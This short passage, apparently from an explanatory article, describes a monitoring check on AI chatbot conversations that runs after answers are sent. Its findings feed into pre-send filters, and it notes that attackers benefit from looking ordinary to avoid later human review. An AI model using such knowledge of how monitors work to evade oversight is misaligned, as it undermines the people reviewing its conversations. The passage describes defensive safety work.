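The check runs after the answer has been sent, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer, though Zhang and colleagues have used its findings to improve the filters that can. It also makes it a little more important for attackers to look ordinary, because a very strange request may get past the filter and still lead a person to read the conversation the next day.
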